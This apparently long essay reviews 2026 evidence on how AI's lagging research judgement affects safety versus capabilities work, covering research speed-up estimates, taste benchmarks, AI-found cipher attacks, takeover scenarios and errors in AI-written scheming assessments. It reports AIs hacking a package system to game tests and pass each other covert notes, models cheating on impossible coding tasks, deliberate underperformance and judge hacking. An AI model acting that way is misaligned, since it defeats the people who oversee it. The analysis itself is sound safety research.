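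Kwa also varied how easily coding can replace other work. If coding is a poor replacement, it must have become at least 23 times faster to produce so much code, but if it is a good one, a much smaller speed-up is enough because researchers then spend more of their time coding. The estimated speed-up for research as a whole stays within about 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of these assumptions.

The weaker point is the count of useful code, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same purpose, and people ask it for things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for that alone cuts the eightfold increase in code to 4.4 times and the research speed-up to 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues thinks the real increase in code could be about 2.5 times, which would give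 a speed-up of only 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5.

A faster researcher still has to wait for computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of AI research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up the research about 1.8 times, and doubling its pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

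Safety research needs less computing power than capabilities research, so labour may count for more in it. If safety researchers also spend half their time on coding, and the exponent on labour in their field is 0.8 (an invented figure), the same 2.8-fold gain would speed up their research 2.3 times. AI without good judgement could therefore help safety more than capabilities in work that mostly involves building and running experiments. But the extra experiments help only if researchers can tell which results are meaningful, and capabilities researchers have scores to help them do that.

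#### How much help METR's estimate implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in the other direction, from the doubled pace of progress to how much AI must be helping researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She notes that models improve through better methods and more computing power, and that AI has mainly sped up work on methods. If each normally supplied half of the progress, methods would have to advance three times as fast for the total to double. She uses a range of two to three times.

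Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, finding methods two to three times as fast requires labour to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first, but she calls the estimate very uncertain. It is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. Such reports deserve some suspicion, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

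Cotra's tenfold gain is hard to get from coding alone, since it would take a hundredfold increase in code in the simplest version of Kwa's model. So if Cotra is roughly right, AI must already be speeding up much of the work besides coding, and its lag in judgement may be smaller in capabilities research than tests like TASTE suggest.

A smaller gain in labour could also explain the doubling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent progress came from discoveries that were easier to make, particularly in reinforcement learning, and not from extra research effort. If so, researchers needed less help to produce the same acceleration. Davidson accepts that the doubling rules out the view that a fixed supply of computing power would cancel almost any gain in labour, but he thinks computing power could become a serious limit later, as labour continues to outgrow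 it. Until then, safety has less of the advantage that kept the seven-factor forecast from being even more lopsided.

### Taste on problems with a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence about judgement by testing how well AI chooses and interprets experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but TasteVal does not test picking the problem. Its eight open-ended tasks resemble work at leading AI companies, and each has a score that the researcher tries to raise.

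To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test choose the experiments and a fixed coding agent run them. The model used each result to decide what to try next, until the experiments had used 40 hours on a powerful AI chip or 120 hours had passed. Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how efficiently the model used computing power for experiments, so a model that reached an expert's score with half as much was scored as having twice the expert's taste.

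The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times as high on taste as the human standard, which was the best attempt by any expert on each task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model might be barely ahead or more than four times as efficient. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task. The model's runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

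Among the leading models, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. At the newer rate, it would rise sixteenfold in a year. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared the final scores that models reached, they found a constant doubling time of 14.6 months over the whole period.

Both results can be true because progress on a hard problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out, so the last small gain in score may take as much computing power as everything before it. A model whose final score is only slightly higher than the expert's may therefore have matched the expert with a fraction of the computing power. Whether taste has accelerated then depends on whether a company is short of computing power or wants the highest possible final score.

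These savings matter a great deal for capabilities research, because computing power for experiments is its scarcest resource and poor taste was supposed to slow it by wasting experiments. If TasteVal is right, the best models now waste fewer experiments than human experts do, at least once someone has chosen a problem and a score. They reached this point much sooner than is assumed in most of the argument about lagging judgement.

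Comparing this with the models' poor results on TASTE, Baig and colleagues' benchmark of safety proposals, doesn't show that AI has taste in capabilities research but not in safety, because the two tests differ in too many ways. TASTE didn't report results for Opus 5.5. More importantly, a model in TasteVal sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, which TASTE doesn't allow. To separate the effect of the field from that of the format, researchers would need to ask models for one-shot judgements about capabilities proposals too.

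Zhong, Xu and colleagues come close to this in *IdeaTaste* (2026). They gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared the proposals with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far short on specific approaches. The benchmark rewards resemblance to what people did, so a model with better ideas would also score badly. Still, the results suggest that AI's weakness at choosing research isn't limited to safety. The weak evaluation designs that models produced in METR's tests fit the same pattern, since designing an evaluation also means deciding what is worth measuring.

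If so, Carlsmith is right that the two fields start with the same disadvantage, but capabilities researchers have an easier way around it. They can let an AI pursue many mediocre ideas and keep those that raise the score. Safety researchers can do this for failures that already have good tests. For the rest, they have to know which ideas are good before the decisive result is in, and TasteVal doesn't measure that part of taste. The remaining delay to capabilities research may then be much shorter than the delay to that part of safety research. In the two-date model, whenever AI's help is worth much more than the human work, the capabilities delay would have to be nearly as long as the safety delay to break even.

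## Whether dangerous capabilities depend on the delayed skills

AI's poor judgement delays a danger only if the danger requires that judgement to be good. Some catastrophes might require little more than skill at problems with checkable answers, while others would require months of planning around people trying to prevent them. Very fast AI research falls in between, because it starts from checkable work but might produce good judgement along the way.

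### Harm from checkable skill

Codebreaking, like breaking into computers, is a checkable skill that can do great damage. A recent target was HAWK, an experimental method for the digital signatures that let a browser confirm a website is genuine. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a team including Leiden researchers designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

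Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's data at risk.

The attack needed little human judgement. The one researcher involved wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. The AI's judgement was uneven. Two agents looked at the key idea, and one rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other made it work. The mistake can have wasted at most part of those 60 hours, and an end-to-end demonstration confirmed that the attack was correct. Anthropic adds that a year earlier, models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

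For a flaw found by an AI to lead to a catastrophe, somebody has to choose a target and exploit the flaw. Criminals or governments using the AI can supply that judgement themselves, so the raw delay for dangers like this is probably close to zero.

Some protective work can be checked too. Defenders can use the same skill to find weaknesses before a system goes into use. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June, before publishing it. Carlsmith is less worried about evaluating AI's work on cybersecurity than about evaluating its conceptual alignment research. So defenders may get AI help at about the same time as attackers, although they also need time to replace vulnerable systems.

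Other protective work has to wait for better judgement. A programmer who wants to fix a program and an intruder who wants to break into it can both ask an AI to find its flaws. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, an interview with Redwood Research's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Patel sees no clean way for a developer to help one and refuse the other. Making sure that a skilled AI won't attack anyone on its own initiative is harder still, and the lag delays this fuzzy safety work.

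### Taking control by outwitting people

An AI trying to take control by deceiving and persuading people would seem to need the delayed skills most. It would have to predict how people will react, hide its aims for months and decide when to act, with little feedback and perhaps only one chance. Patel asks whether an AI could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson in the Texas politics of the 1940s. He doubts that an AI could learn this from today's training, because nobody can build a realistic simulation of a long negotiation or a political career. If he is right, slow progress on hard-to-verify tasks would also delay an AI's ability to take control this way.

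Poor judgement might also make an AI give itself away. Patel describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which AIs inside the company tried to do better on tests by hacking a system that distributes software packages and using it to leave each other secret notes. People took more than a month to catch the scheme. The incident shows that AIs can already cooperate covertly without a politician's understanding of people, though this attempt was clumsy enough that it eventually made the system fail.

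Patel expects that attempts at anything larger would cause smaller disasters first and give society a reason to act. Greenblatt is less confident that developers would learn the right lesson. Developers might train their AIs not to repeat the cheating they had caught, while still rewarding cheating they hadn't noticed. Incidents would then become rarer, but the remaining ones would be more serious and harder to detect.

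An AI may not need to outwit anyone, which is a bigger problem for the optimistic view. Greenblatt argues that AIs that are extremely good at designing chips, factories and robots could transform the world "even if they're not that good at playing politics". Patel compares them to someone who arrives in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns and doesn't need to win over Parliament. People might come to depend on an economy that AIs built and nobody else understands.

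A takeover could also begin without a long-standing secret plan. In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AIs already run much of the economy, and training has led them to pursue high scores. One of them finds that seizing control is an easier way to get a high score than doing its job, and the others join in once it starts. This still requires coordination, but much less insight into people than a political conspiracy would.

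How much judgement an AI needs to take over also depends on human defences. Carlsmith describes people as more vulnerable when AIs could seize power in many ways, or when a few AIs could do it without much coordination. If people secure their computers and watch closely for rogue AIs, an AI would have to plan more carefully to get past them. If they leave open a route that needs only technical skill, an AI's poor judgement protects them much less.

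### Automated AI research

Of the dangerous capabilities, the ability to do AI research is the most likely to remove the lag as it develops. Greenblatt describes how a developer could give an AI a small amount of computing power, ask it to train a model and score the result. The developer could also plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward the AI for finding it. Such tasks give more useful feedback than many mathematical problems, because a researcher trying to double training speed can measure partial progress. Separate improvements can also usually be combined.

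Greenblatt expects practice on many small tasks to give AIs much of the intuition that human researchers have. His median forecast for full automation of AI research is about 2031. He then expects a single year to bring as much progress as four or five years at roughly the recent pace.

Patel doubts that the practice will carry over so well. Some important advances came from new ways of thinking about a problem. One was the discovery of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more data and computing power. Developers have also had to use models to discover that they were disappointing. Greenblatt agrees that it will be hard to learn how to make decisions about the largest experiments, since a company can afford only a few of them. But he notes that companies can get more attempts by working with smaller models. Poor judgement would then make automated research less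 efficient but not prevent it, which fits the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

Greenblatt expects AIs' judgement to improve as they advance. He struggles to name a hard-to-verify field in which models didn't improve a good deal between GPT-4 and Mythos. Even so, he fears what he calls a "sloppocalypse", in which AIs are superb at the most checkable parts of AI research but careless about the subtle parts of safety. In this scenario, they build successors that are more misaligned and better at making problems look solved, while competition keeps companies from stopping. This could still be corrected if the AIs became good enough at safety in time, because each generation would then make the next one safer.

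Whether AIs become good enough at safety research in time to help depends on how far their judgement lags. Suppose AI progress runs at 4.5 times its ordinary pace for a year and ends with a system that nobody can control. If AIs need two years of progress at the ordinary pace to become good enough, they reach that point after a little over five months and have almost seven months left to help. If they need four years, they reach it after nearly eleven months and have about six weeks left.

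Six weeks might be enough, because AIs could do research very quickly. Redwood Research estimates that AIs as capable as top human experts might run more than thirty times faster than people. It tentatively gives them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they are already trustworthy and wise enough to handle work nobody can check, and if they have perhaps a month's lead over outside threats, such as a reckless competitor. The estimate therefore gives little reassurance if AIs have only just acquired good judgement and nobody has had time to find out whether they can be trusted.

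### Does the ability to take control imply the ability to help?

Carlsmith expects that an AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts. If this is correct, it would limit the damage from the lag, because somebody would probably have an AI capable of that research for at least a short time before the catastrophe. In support, Carlsmith points out that rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. Like people, an AI that builds a more powerful successor risks that the successor won't share its goals.

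This reason is weaker than it first appears because an AI could seize control first and work on alignment afterwards. It might also fail at alignment and lose control to its own successor, which Carlsmith notes would be no better for people.

Dangerous capabilities most plausibly depend on the delayed skills in an AI that takes control by outwitting people, since that requires some of the same judgement as alignment research. The dependence is less plausible for an AI that relies on technical skill. In Greenblatt's sloppocalypse scenario, the AIs are dangerous because they are bad at alignment research and build successors they don't understand. One of those successors might be good at alignment research, but by then there may be very little time to use its help. Redwood Research also lists abilities that AIs would need to take over safety work from people but might not need to automate AI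 research, such as anticipating safety problems and making good strategic decisions with hardly any feedback.

#### Being able, doing it and knowing that it is right

Even if the implication holds, an AI that can do alignment research may not do it when asked, and people may not recognise good work when they get it. Another of Anthropic's results shows both problems in a field with much clearer answers. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model wouldn't engage with the problem because it thought success was impossible. After a few short messages urging it to look for new ideas and not to switch to an easier target, it found an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best.

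Carlsmith would say that the model had the ability all along, because he counts an AI as able to do a task if a different prompt is enough to bring that ability out. But although the model developed the attack in about a week, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, and they couldn't run the attack from start to finish, as they could with HAWK.

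Alignment researchers face worse versions of both problems. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* observed that AIs seemed to hardly try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. They may have abilities they aren't using, but an AI that couldn't do the work might look much the same. Carlsmith suggests several reasons a capable AI might do poor research. For example, developers may not have put enough effort into adapting it to the job, or it may be holding back deliberately.

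He also points out that people usually know something about a colleague when they judge her research. If they know she is trying to get the right answer, they only have to look for honest mistakes. They have less reason to assume that an AI is trying to get the right answer. On the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, reviewers may even reject correct work because it conflicts with an error they all share. All of this can delay the date when AI help begins in the two-date model.

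### When judgement arrives with the danger

If judgement comes only as a by-product of training on checkable tasks, as Carlsmith fears, the first AI to have it may be far more powerful than safety research needs. How much more powerful depends on what judgement requires. Redwood Research considers whether AIs need to learn as efficiently as top human experts before they can take over safety work. Such AIs would probably be vastly superhuman in most fields, because they can train on much more data than any person could study. Redwood tentatively concludes that AIs won't need to learn so efficiently, since they can compensate with more data. If so, AIs could become useful for safety research before they are vastly superhuman in most fields.

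The stronger the helper, the weaker the evidence people have about its work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a careful argument that a new system is safe is less reassuring if its author could have argued just as carefully that the system is unsafe.

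A long lag also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism about scheming. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He found it plausible that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research wouldn't be scheming either, if they came soon and were trained in similar ways. Years of heavier training on checkable tasks would make those AIs less similar to the 2025 models.

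People could still try to get useful work from an AI that might be scheming, though Carlsmith thinks this is very dangerous and would depend on strict checking. He is therefore more hopeful about experiments and mathematics than about conceptual research. So a powerful AI that arrived late could help most with work that earlier AIs could probably already do. Researchers would have the least reason to trust its judgement on the fuzzy questions they had been waiting for it to answer.

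The strongest version of this worry assumes that judgement hardly improves until AIs are already very powerful. Greenblatt's observation about hard-to-verify fields counts against that, as does METR's finding that models have become better at designing evaluations. Gradual improvement would let researchers hand over hard-to-verify work in stages and learn from the AIs' mistakes while the AIs were still fairly easy to control. But even if judgement improves gradually, technical skill may improve faster, in which case AIs may still become dangerous before they are good enough for the hardest safety work.

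### The net effect for each danger

In the two-date model, the sign of the net effect depends on how far the lag postpones the danger compared with AI's help.

| Danger | Likely effect of the lag on safety | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from checkable skill | Negative for fuzzy safety work; close to zero for checkable defences | People using the AI can supply any judgement that the harm requires |
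| Loss of control by outwitting people | Positive, but perhaps only by the value of the extra human work | No easier route to control needs only technical skill |
| Rapid automated AI research | Probably negative | AI research can reach a dangerous level before AIs are good enough at fuzzy safety work |

The third row is the least certain. The effect would be positive if poor decisions about large experiments slowed AI research for long enough, but close to zero if judgement carried over from training on checkable tasks with hardly any lag.

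The positive effect in the second row could also end early. If automated AI research produces good judgement as a by-product, an AI too clumsy to outwit people could have a successor that can within months. Poor judgement would then protect people from that kind of takeover only until AI research speeds up, no matter how long AIs would have taken to learn politics at today's pace.

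## How unnoticed errors can make safety research misleading

Unnoticed errors in AI's contributions to alignment research can be worse than delays. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment of a badly misaligned model, even if none of the agents is scheming. The developer might then release a model that it would have held back without the assessment.

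### The argument step by step

The argument concerns the plan in which each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming. This estimate has to be low enough to justify releasing the agent. It also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the agents given a 1% chance of scheming are in fact scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming, so nobody is sabotaging the research. They also set aside the case where people and AI know they have failed to find a way to align the next agent, since that agent could then be held back. That leaves the case where people and AI fail but believe they have succeeded.

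1. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model on real chances to do harm, so they must judge what substitutes such as honesty tests imply about it.
2. They must then combine many findings into one estimate. The findings share assumptions and methods, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence.
3. Both tasks are hard to supervise, so AI trained on human judgement will make mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.
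4. The event that exposes a mistake could be a catastrophe, so the judgement has to be right the first time.

An AI can produce misleading safety research without having a hidden plan. Fernandez, commenting on a post about AIs that try to look successful, notes that motivated reasoning and confabulation learned in training are enough.

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. To argue that automation makes things worse, Bowkis and colleagues need to show both that AI's alignment research will contain errors and that those errors will be harder to find than the ones people make.

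The paper's examples from current models don't establish that. Models oversell unfinished work, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Errors in one result and errors in combining many

Even when an experiment is done well, an error can survive in the judgement about what its result shows. Suppose an agent trains a small model to lie, builds a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and finds that the detector catches 95% of the lies. The code works and the figure is correct. The agent concludes that the detector will also catch lies in the next large model, but that model represents lies differently, so the detector misses them.

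Such a mistake can spread if agents start to invent the measures they try to improve, because a flaw in one measure will affect every later project that optimises it.

The other kind of error can happen even when every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model learned to imitate, so they all fail if that theory is wrong.

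In a hypothetical example, ten papers each report a finding that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. A developer who starts with even odds and treats the papers as independent doubles the odds of safety ten times, to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

Now suppose that the developer, after reading all ten papers, still sees a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false. If it is false, the papers are no evidence either way and the odds are still even. The chance of scheming is

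0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about fifty times the first answer. Almost all of it comes from the one case in ten where the papers are worthless, so extra papers that make the same assumption hardly help.

| Number of papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5% |
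| 20 | 0.0001% | 5% |

Adding papers that rest on a different assumption helps much more. If five papers rest on one assumption and five on another, and the developer thinks each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming falls to about 1.1%. There is then an 81% chance that all ten papers count, an 18% chance that five do, and a 1% chance that none do.

The 10% has to be the doubt that remains after reading the papers, because a run of passed tests can be a reason to doubt the tests. Suppose a safe agent passes each test 80% of the time and a scheming one 40%, but every agent passes if the assumption behind the tests is false. When the tests work, even a safe agent passes all ten only about 11% of the time. A developer who began with a 0.6% doubt about the assumption should therefore raise it to about 10% after ten passes. If a false assumption made the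 results random instead, ten passes would also be evidence that the assumption is true. So it matters whether a faulty method would tend to make models look safe or would just produce random results.

Real research is messier than this example. Three groups of papers can depend on each other even if no two papers seem connected. The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might rely on the reasonable assumption that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next agent learns to do this, all of those papers become unreliable at once.

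Banks made a comparable mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They priced mortgage securities using correlations estimated from years when house prices had only gone up. The mathematics was sound for those years, but when prices fell, loans that had looked like separate risks defaulted together.

### Are AI's errors harder to notice?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder for reviewers to spot. These are arguments rather than measurements, and some are much stronger than others.

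If an AI's papers contain a hundred errors and reviewers catch ninety, training on the reviewers' verdicts removes those ninety and leaves the ten they can't see. The reviewers then find nothing wrong and may decide that the AI has become reliable. The research has improved, but the reviewers are no better at judging it. If training also rewards persuasive new errors, the research becomes worse than it was before.

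Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, gave an example from the board game Go in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A program trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, a good amateur, says his own play suffers when he faces too many weak opponents. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, so AI differs only in degree, but an AI in training may receive more judgments than a person does in a whole career. This seems to be the best supported of the five reasons.

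**Unfamiliar mistakes.** An AI agent might make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, and a reviewer might not think to look for them. For example, it might put its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name. That mistake is easy to prevent once somebody has noticed it. Subtler leaks are harder to stop, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people don't see. But if people and AIs make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's errors.

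Copies of an agent probably make the same mistakes because they have the same weights, whereas human teams differ in their training and prejudices. Agents that learned from the same reward model also share its biases. The Anthropic experiments on weak-to-strong supervision offer some indirect support, since nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few approaches. This shows that the agents had similar ideas, but not that they make the same mistakes.

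Agents can write far more papers than people can read carefully, and reviewers in a hurry miss more errors. There are also more possible connections between papers to consider, since ten papers form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but would then depend on the agent's judgement.

**Arguments that people can't follow.** An argument that a superintelligence is safe might use concepts that no human has, and then no human reviewer could find a mistake in it. This is the most worrying reason that errors could go unnoticed, but also the most distant. It hardly applies to an AI that does research at about the human level, which is the kind that developers hope to build first.

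Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it, and expects people to do both with AI research, as they do with most things. A developer might trust an agent's papers partly because it understands how it trained the agent. This understanding helps against scattered mistakes. But the same training affects every paper the agent writes, so a developer that is wrong about the training will be wrong about all the papers at once.

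### Two remedies and their obstacles

If human approval is an unreliable teacher, developers need some other way to give AI good judgement. Bowkis and colleagues consider two.

#### Learning from easier tasks

The first is to train an agent on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a developer could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and check its predictions against the known results. An agent that did this well might have learned what makes models lie, and could use that knowledge to design a new experiment that shows whether a model is honest.

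It is hard to find out whether the agent has learned this. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still know little about honesty. People can't find out from its new experiments either, because they can't reliably judge them. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, which are developing a theory of how skills carry over that can predict the result, or getting better at judging the hard task. They are less worried about whether an agent will keep its skills when it moves from training to real use, because developers can keep training it on the work it does there.

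Irving distrusts this kind of carry-over partly because of his experience at Google DeepMind. Around 2022, his team had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still gave acceptable answers to factual questions, but it would write horribly racist poems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that better models may well generalise better, though he thinks companies rely on this too much. One old and much weaker model isn't strong evidence about current ones, but it does show how natural it can be to assume that a lesson has carried over. A failure to carry over judgement about safety experiments wouldn't be obvious in the way that a racist poem is.

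#### Breaking a judgement into parts

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which would break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. In AI debate, for instance, the two sides would argue until they reached a single point that determined the answer, and the human judge would decide only that point.

One obstacle is that the parts may need judgement too. An assessor might have to decide how much evidence an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model provides about whether a particular large model is scheming. Experts could disagree about that as much as they did about the original question. Bowkis and colleagues still think the method is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in alignment research.

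The second obstacle is putting the parts back together. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, where the conclusion follows if every step is right, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other. In the ten-paper example, judges could evaluate every paper correctly and still arrive at 0.1% instead of 5%. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed drawing the dependencies as a network and including them in the calculation. This would correctly account for any connection somebody had put in the network, but it wouldn't reveal an assumption that everyone had overlooked.

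Experiments with people revealed a further problem with debate. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people argue about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems in context. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the flaw was, and the honest debater could say only that there must be one somewhere. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers still don't have a good solution, and that the same problem could affect other forms of scalable oversight. Researchers can't test it properly with today's models because the models' debates lose accuracy after a few turns.

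Simpler versions of AI debate already help with some work. Jacob Pfau's *Scalable oversight at Resolution* re-examines experiments in which AI critics attack a proposed solution and other AIs defend it. Averaging a judge's scores over several ordinary critics helped a lot, but searching for the most damaging critic added very little, except in one programming setup. He says that combining opinions in this debate-like way did about 20 percentage points better than voting or consensus methods. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the critics share. Another of his updates reports that training models on debate games made their proposals more accurate but also led to "judge hacking", in which models win the judge over by exploiting its weaknesses.

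### Leike's reply and the rejoinder

Jan Leike is much more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he sets much the same intermediate goal as Carlsmith: an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that people should trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects people to be able to read and understand its work, because alignment research is their field. If it sometimes lacks taste, he says, it can try many ideas, and people can keep the interesting results and have it repeat them many times.

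He also gives an example of researchers finding a flaw that could have undermined many tests at once. Anthropic's researchers discovered that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much better at recognising tests, and removed it. The final model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. So shared errors can be found, at least if researchers already know what to look for and can look inside the model.

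Pfau, another co-author, responded in a comment before the paper came out. He thinks whether an AI's taste is good enough on average isn't the main question. Science works even though individual scientists have unreliable judgement, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Science would lose that protection if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research. Reviewers also couldn't concentrate on the parts that take judgement, because all of the work does. Even an agent that is only writing code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. As models move beyond what people can do, they will also have less human work to learn good judgement from.

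Leike agreed that shared errors are a worry. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research but people still evaluate the important results, and he thinks they can use what they find to steer the AI around its errors. He accepted that research is full of judgement calls but said most of them "arguably don't matter that much". He also conceded that getting models to do better work on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points in the plan. He thinks an AI needs only human-level judgement to begin with, so developers can collect examples from alignment researchers to teach it. Going far beyond that level would be a problem for the AI researcher to solve.

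The two positions are closer than they look. If only one judgement call in a thousand matters, a programme with 100,000 of them still has a hundred that matter. Even if Leike is right that reviewers can ignore nearly all of them, reviewers would still need to know which hundred to check. Repeating results, as he suggests, can show whether a result was a fluke. But when the same model repeats its own experiment with the same assumptions, it adds papers to the last column of the table above, where the chance of scheming stays at 5%.

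Human evaluation is the better part of his answer. It works for any error that a careful expert would recognise, which probably includes most errors at first. It works less well for hard-to-supervise tasks, where the experts are wrong too. In a further reply, the critic added that a very productive AI might develop good taste it can't explain, as scientists do after years in a field. People would then have to either follow its taste without understanding it or give up much of the speed they had hoped for.

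One practical response is to restore some independence between checks. Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with experiments so that a false result has to pass two different kinds of check. It also plans to have models check their work against a model from another family. In the worked example, going from one shared assumption to two separate ones cut the risk from 5% to about 1%, so the gain could be large. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their developers read the same papers, so the models may still share errors. Resolution isn't confident that automation will succeed in time and expects some mistakes to be very hard to catch. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the funding is certain and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and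 computing needs.

### When AI research adds less than nothing

One reader of the paper objected that developers won't be so easily misled. They will know that AI research contains mistakes, even if they can't tell where, and will give it less weight than research by people they trust. They might change their minds only as much in response to a million AI papers as they would to a few thousand human ones. Most of the AI's work would then be wasted because of its poor judgement, but it would do little harm.

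That is true if developers discount the research as a whole, but discounting each paper separately isn't enough. Suppose the developer in the example multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.4 for each paper instead of 2. After ten papers, its estimate of the chance of scheming is 3%, already below the correct 5%, and after twenty it is back down to 0.1%. An AI that can write thousands of papers will overcome any fixed discount per paper.

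The same example can show when the research does harm. Suppose releasing a safe model does one unit of good, and nothing else matters. With even odds and no research, a developer should release the model only if a scheming one would do less than one unit of harm. At a 5% chance of scheming, release is worthwhile if the harm would be less than about 19 units. But a developer who treats the ten papers as independent will release the model if the harm would be less than about 1,000 units. If the actual harm would be between 19 and 1,000 units, the papers lead to a release that does more harm than good on average, and it would have been better if nobody had written them. Ten more papers of the same kind would raise the top of that range to about a million without changing the bottom.

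Misleading safety research does harm by changing decisions. If competition would have led a developer to release a model anyway, a mistaken assessment adds little danger, and any method from the same research that really improves the model is a gain. A better way to reduce sycophancy, confirmed on good tests, is therefore unlikely to be harmful overall. Research is most likely to do harm when it is mainly used to justify a risk that people would otherwise have refused to take.

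Safety research written by AI can also have negative value by using up people's time. If a safety team spends half its week checking AI-written papers and learns less from them than it would have from its own experiments, the team is worse off even if it never believes a false result.

In the two-date model, a is negative in both cases, and it would be better for AI's help to come later, but poor judgement doesn't ensure that it will. Agents can already write code, run experiments and draft papers, and companies have strong reasons to use them before their judgement is good. The lag could produce a period in which AI does a great deal of safety research that neither it nor anyone else can evaluate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he expects the softer skills to lag, but not by years. That would make the period short, but he expects it to fall in the same few years in which developers decide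 whether to build superintelligence.

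## What can be done while AI judgement lags

Even if AI's judgement lags only briefly, how people use that time matters. The two-date model gives three ways to get more safety work done before the danger arrives: people can do more of it themselves, get AI's help sooner, or delay the danger. Some options could start now, while others need competitors to agree or models to improve.

### Choosing the questions while AI does the engineering

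People can concentrate on work that AI can't yet do. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa tried to identify that work for a team that both does and funds alignment research.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
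| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | AI could take over much of the experimental work by mid-2027, and theory later |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining AI deception well enough to test for it | AI makes people perhaps twice as productive, with no big change for 18 months |
| Deciding what matters | Choosing which research direction deserves effort | Probably the last work that AI takes over |

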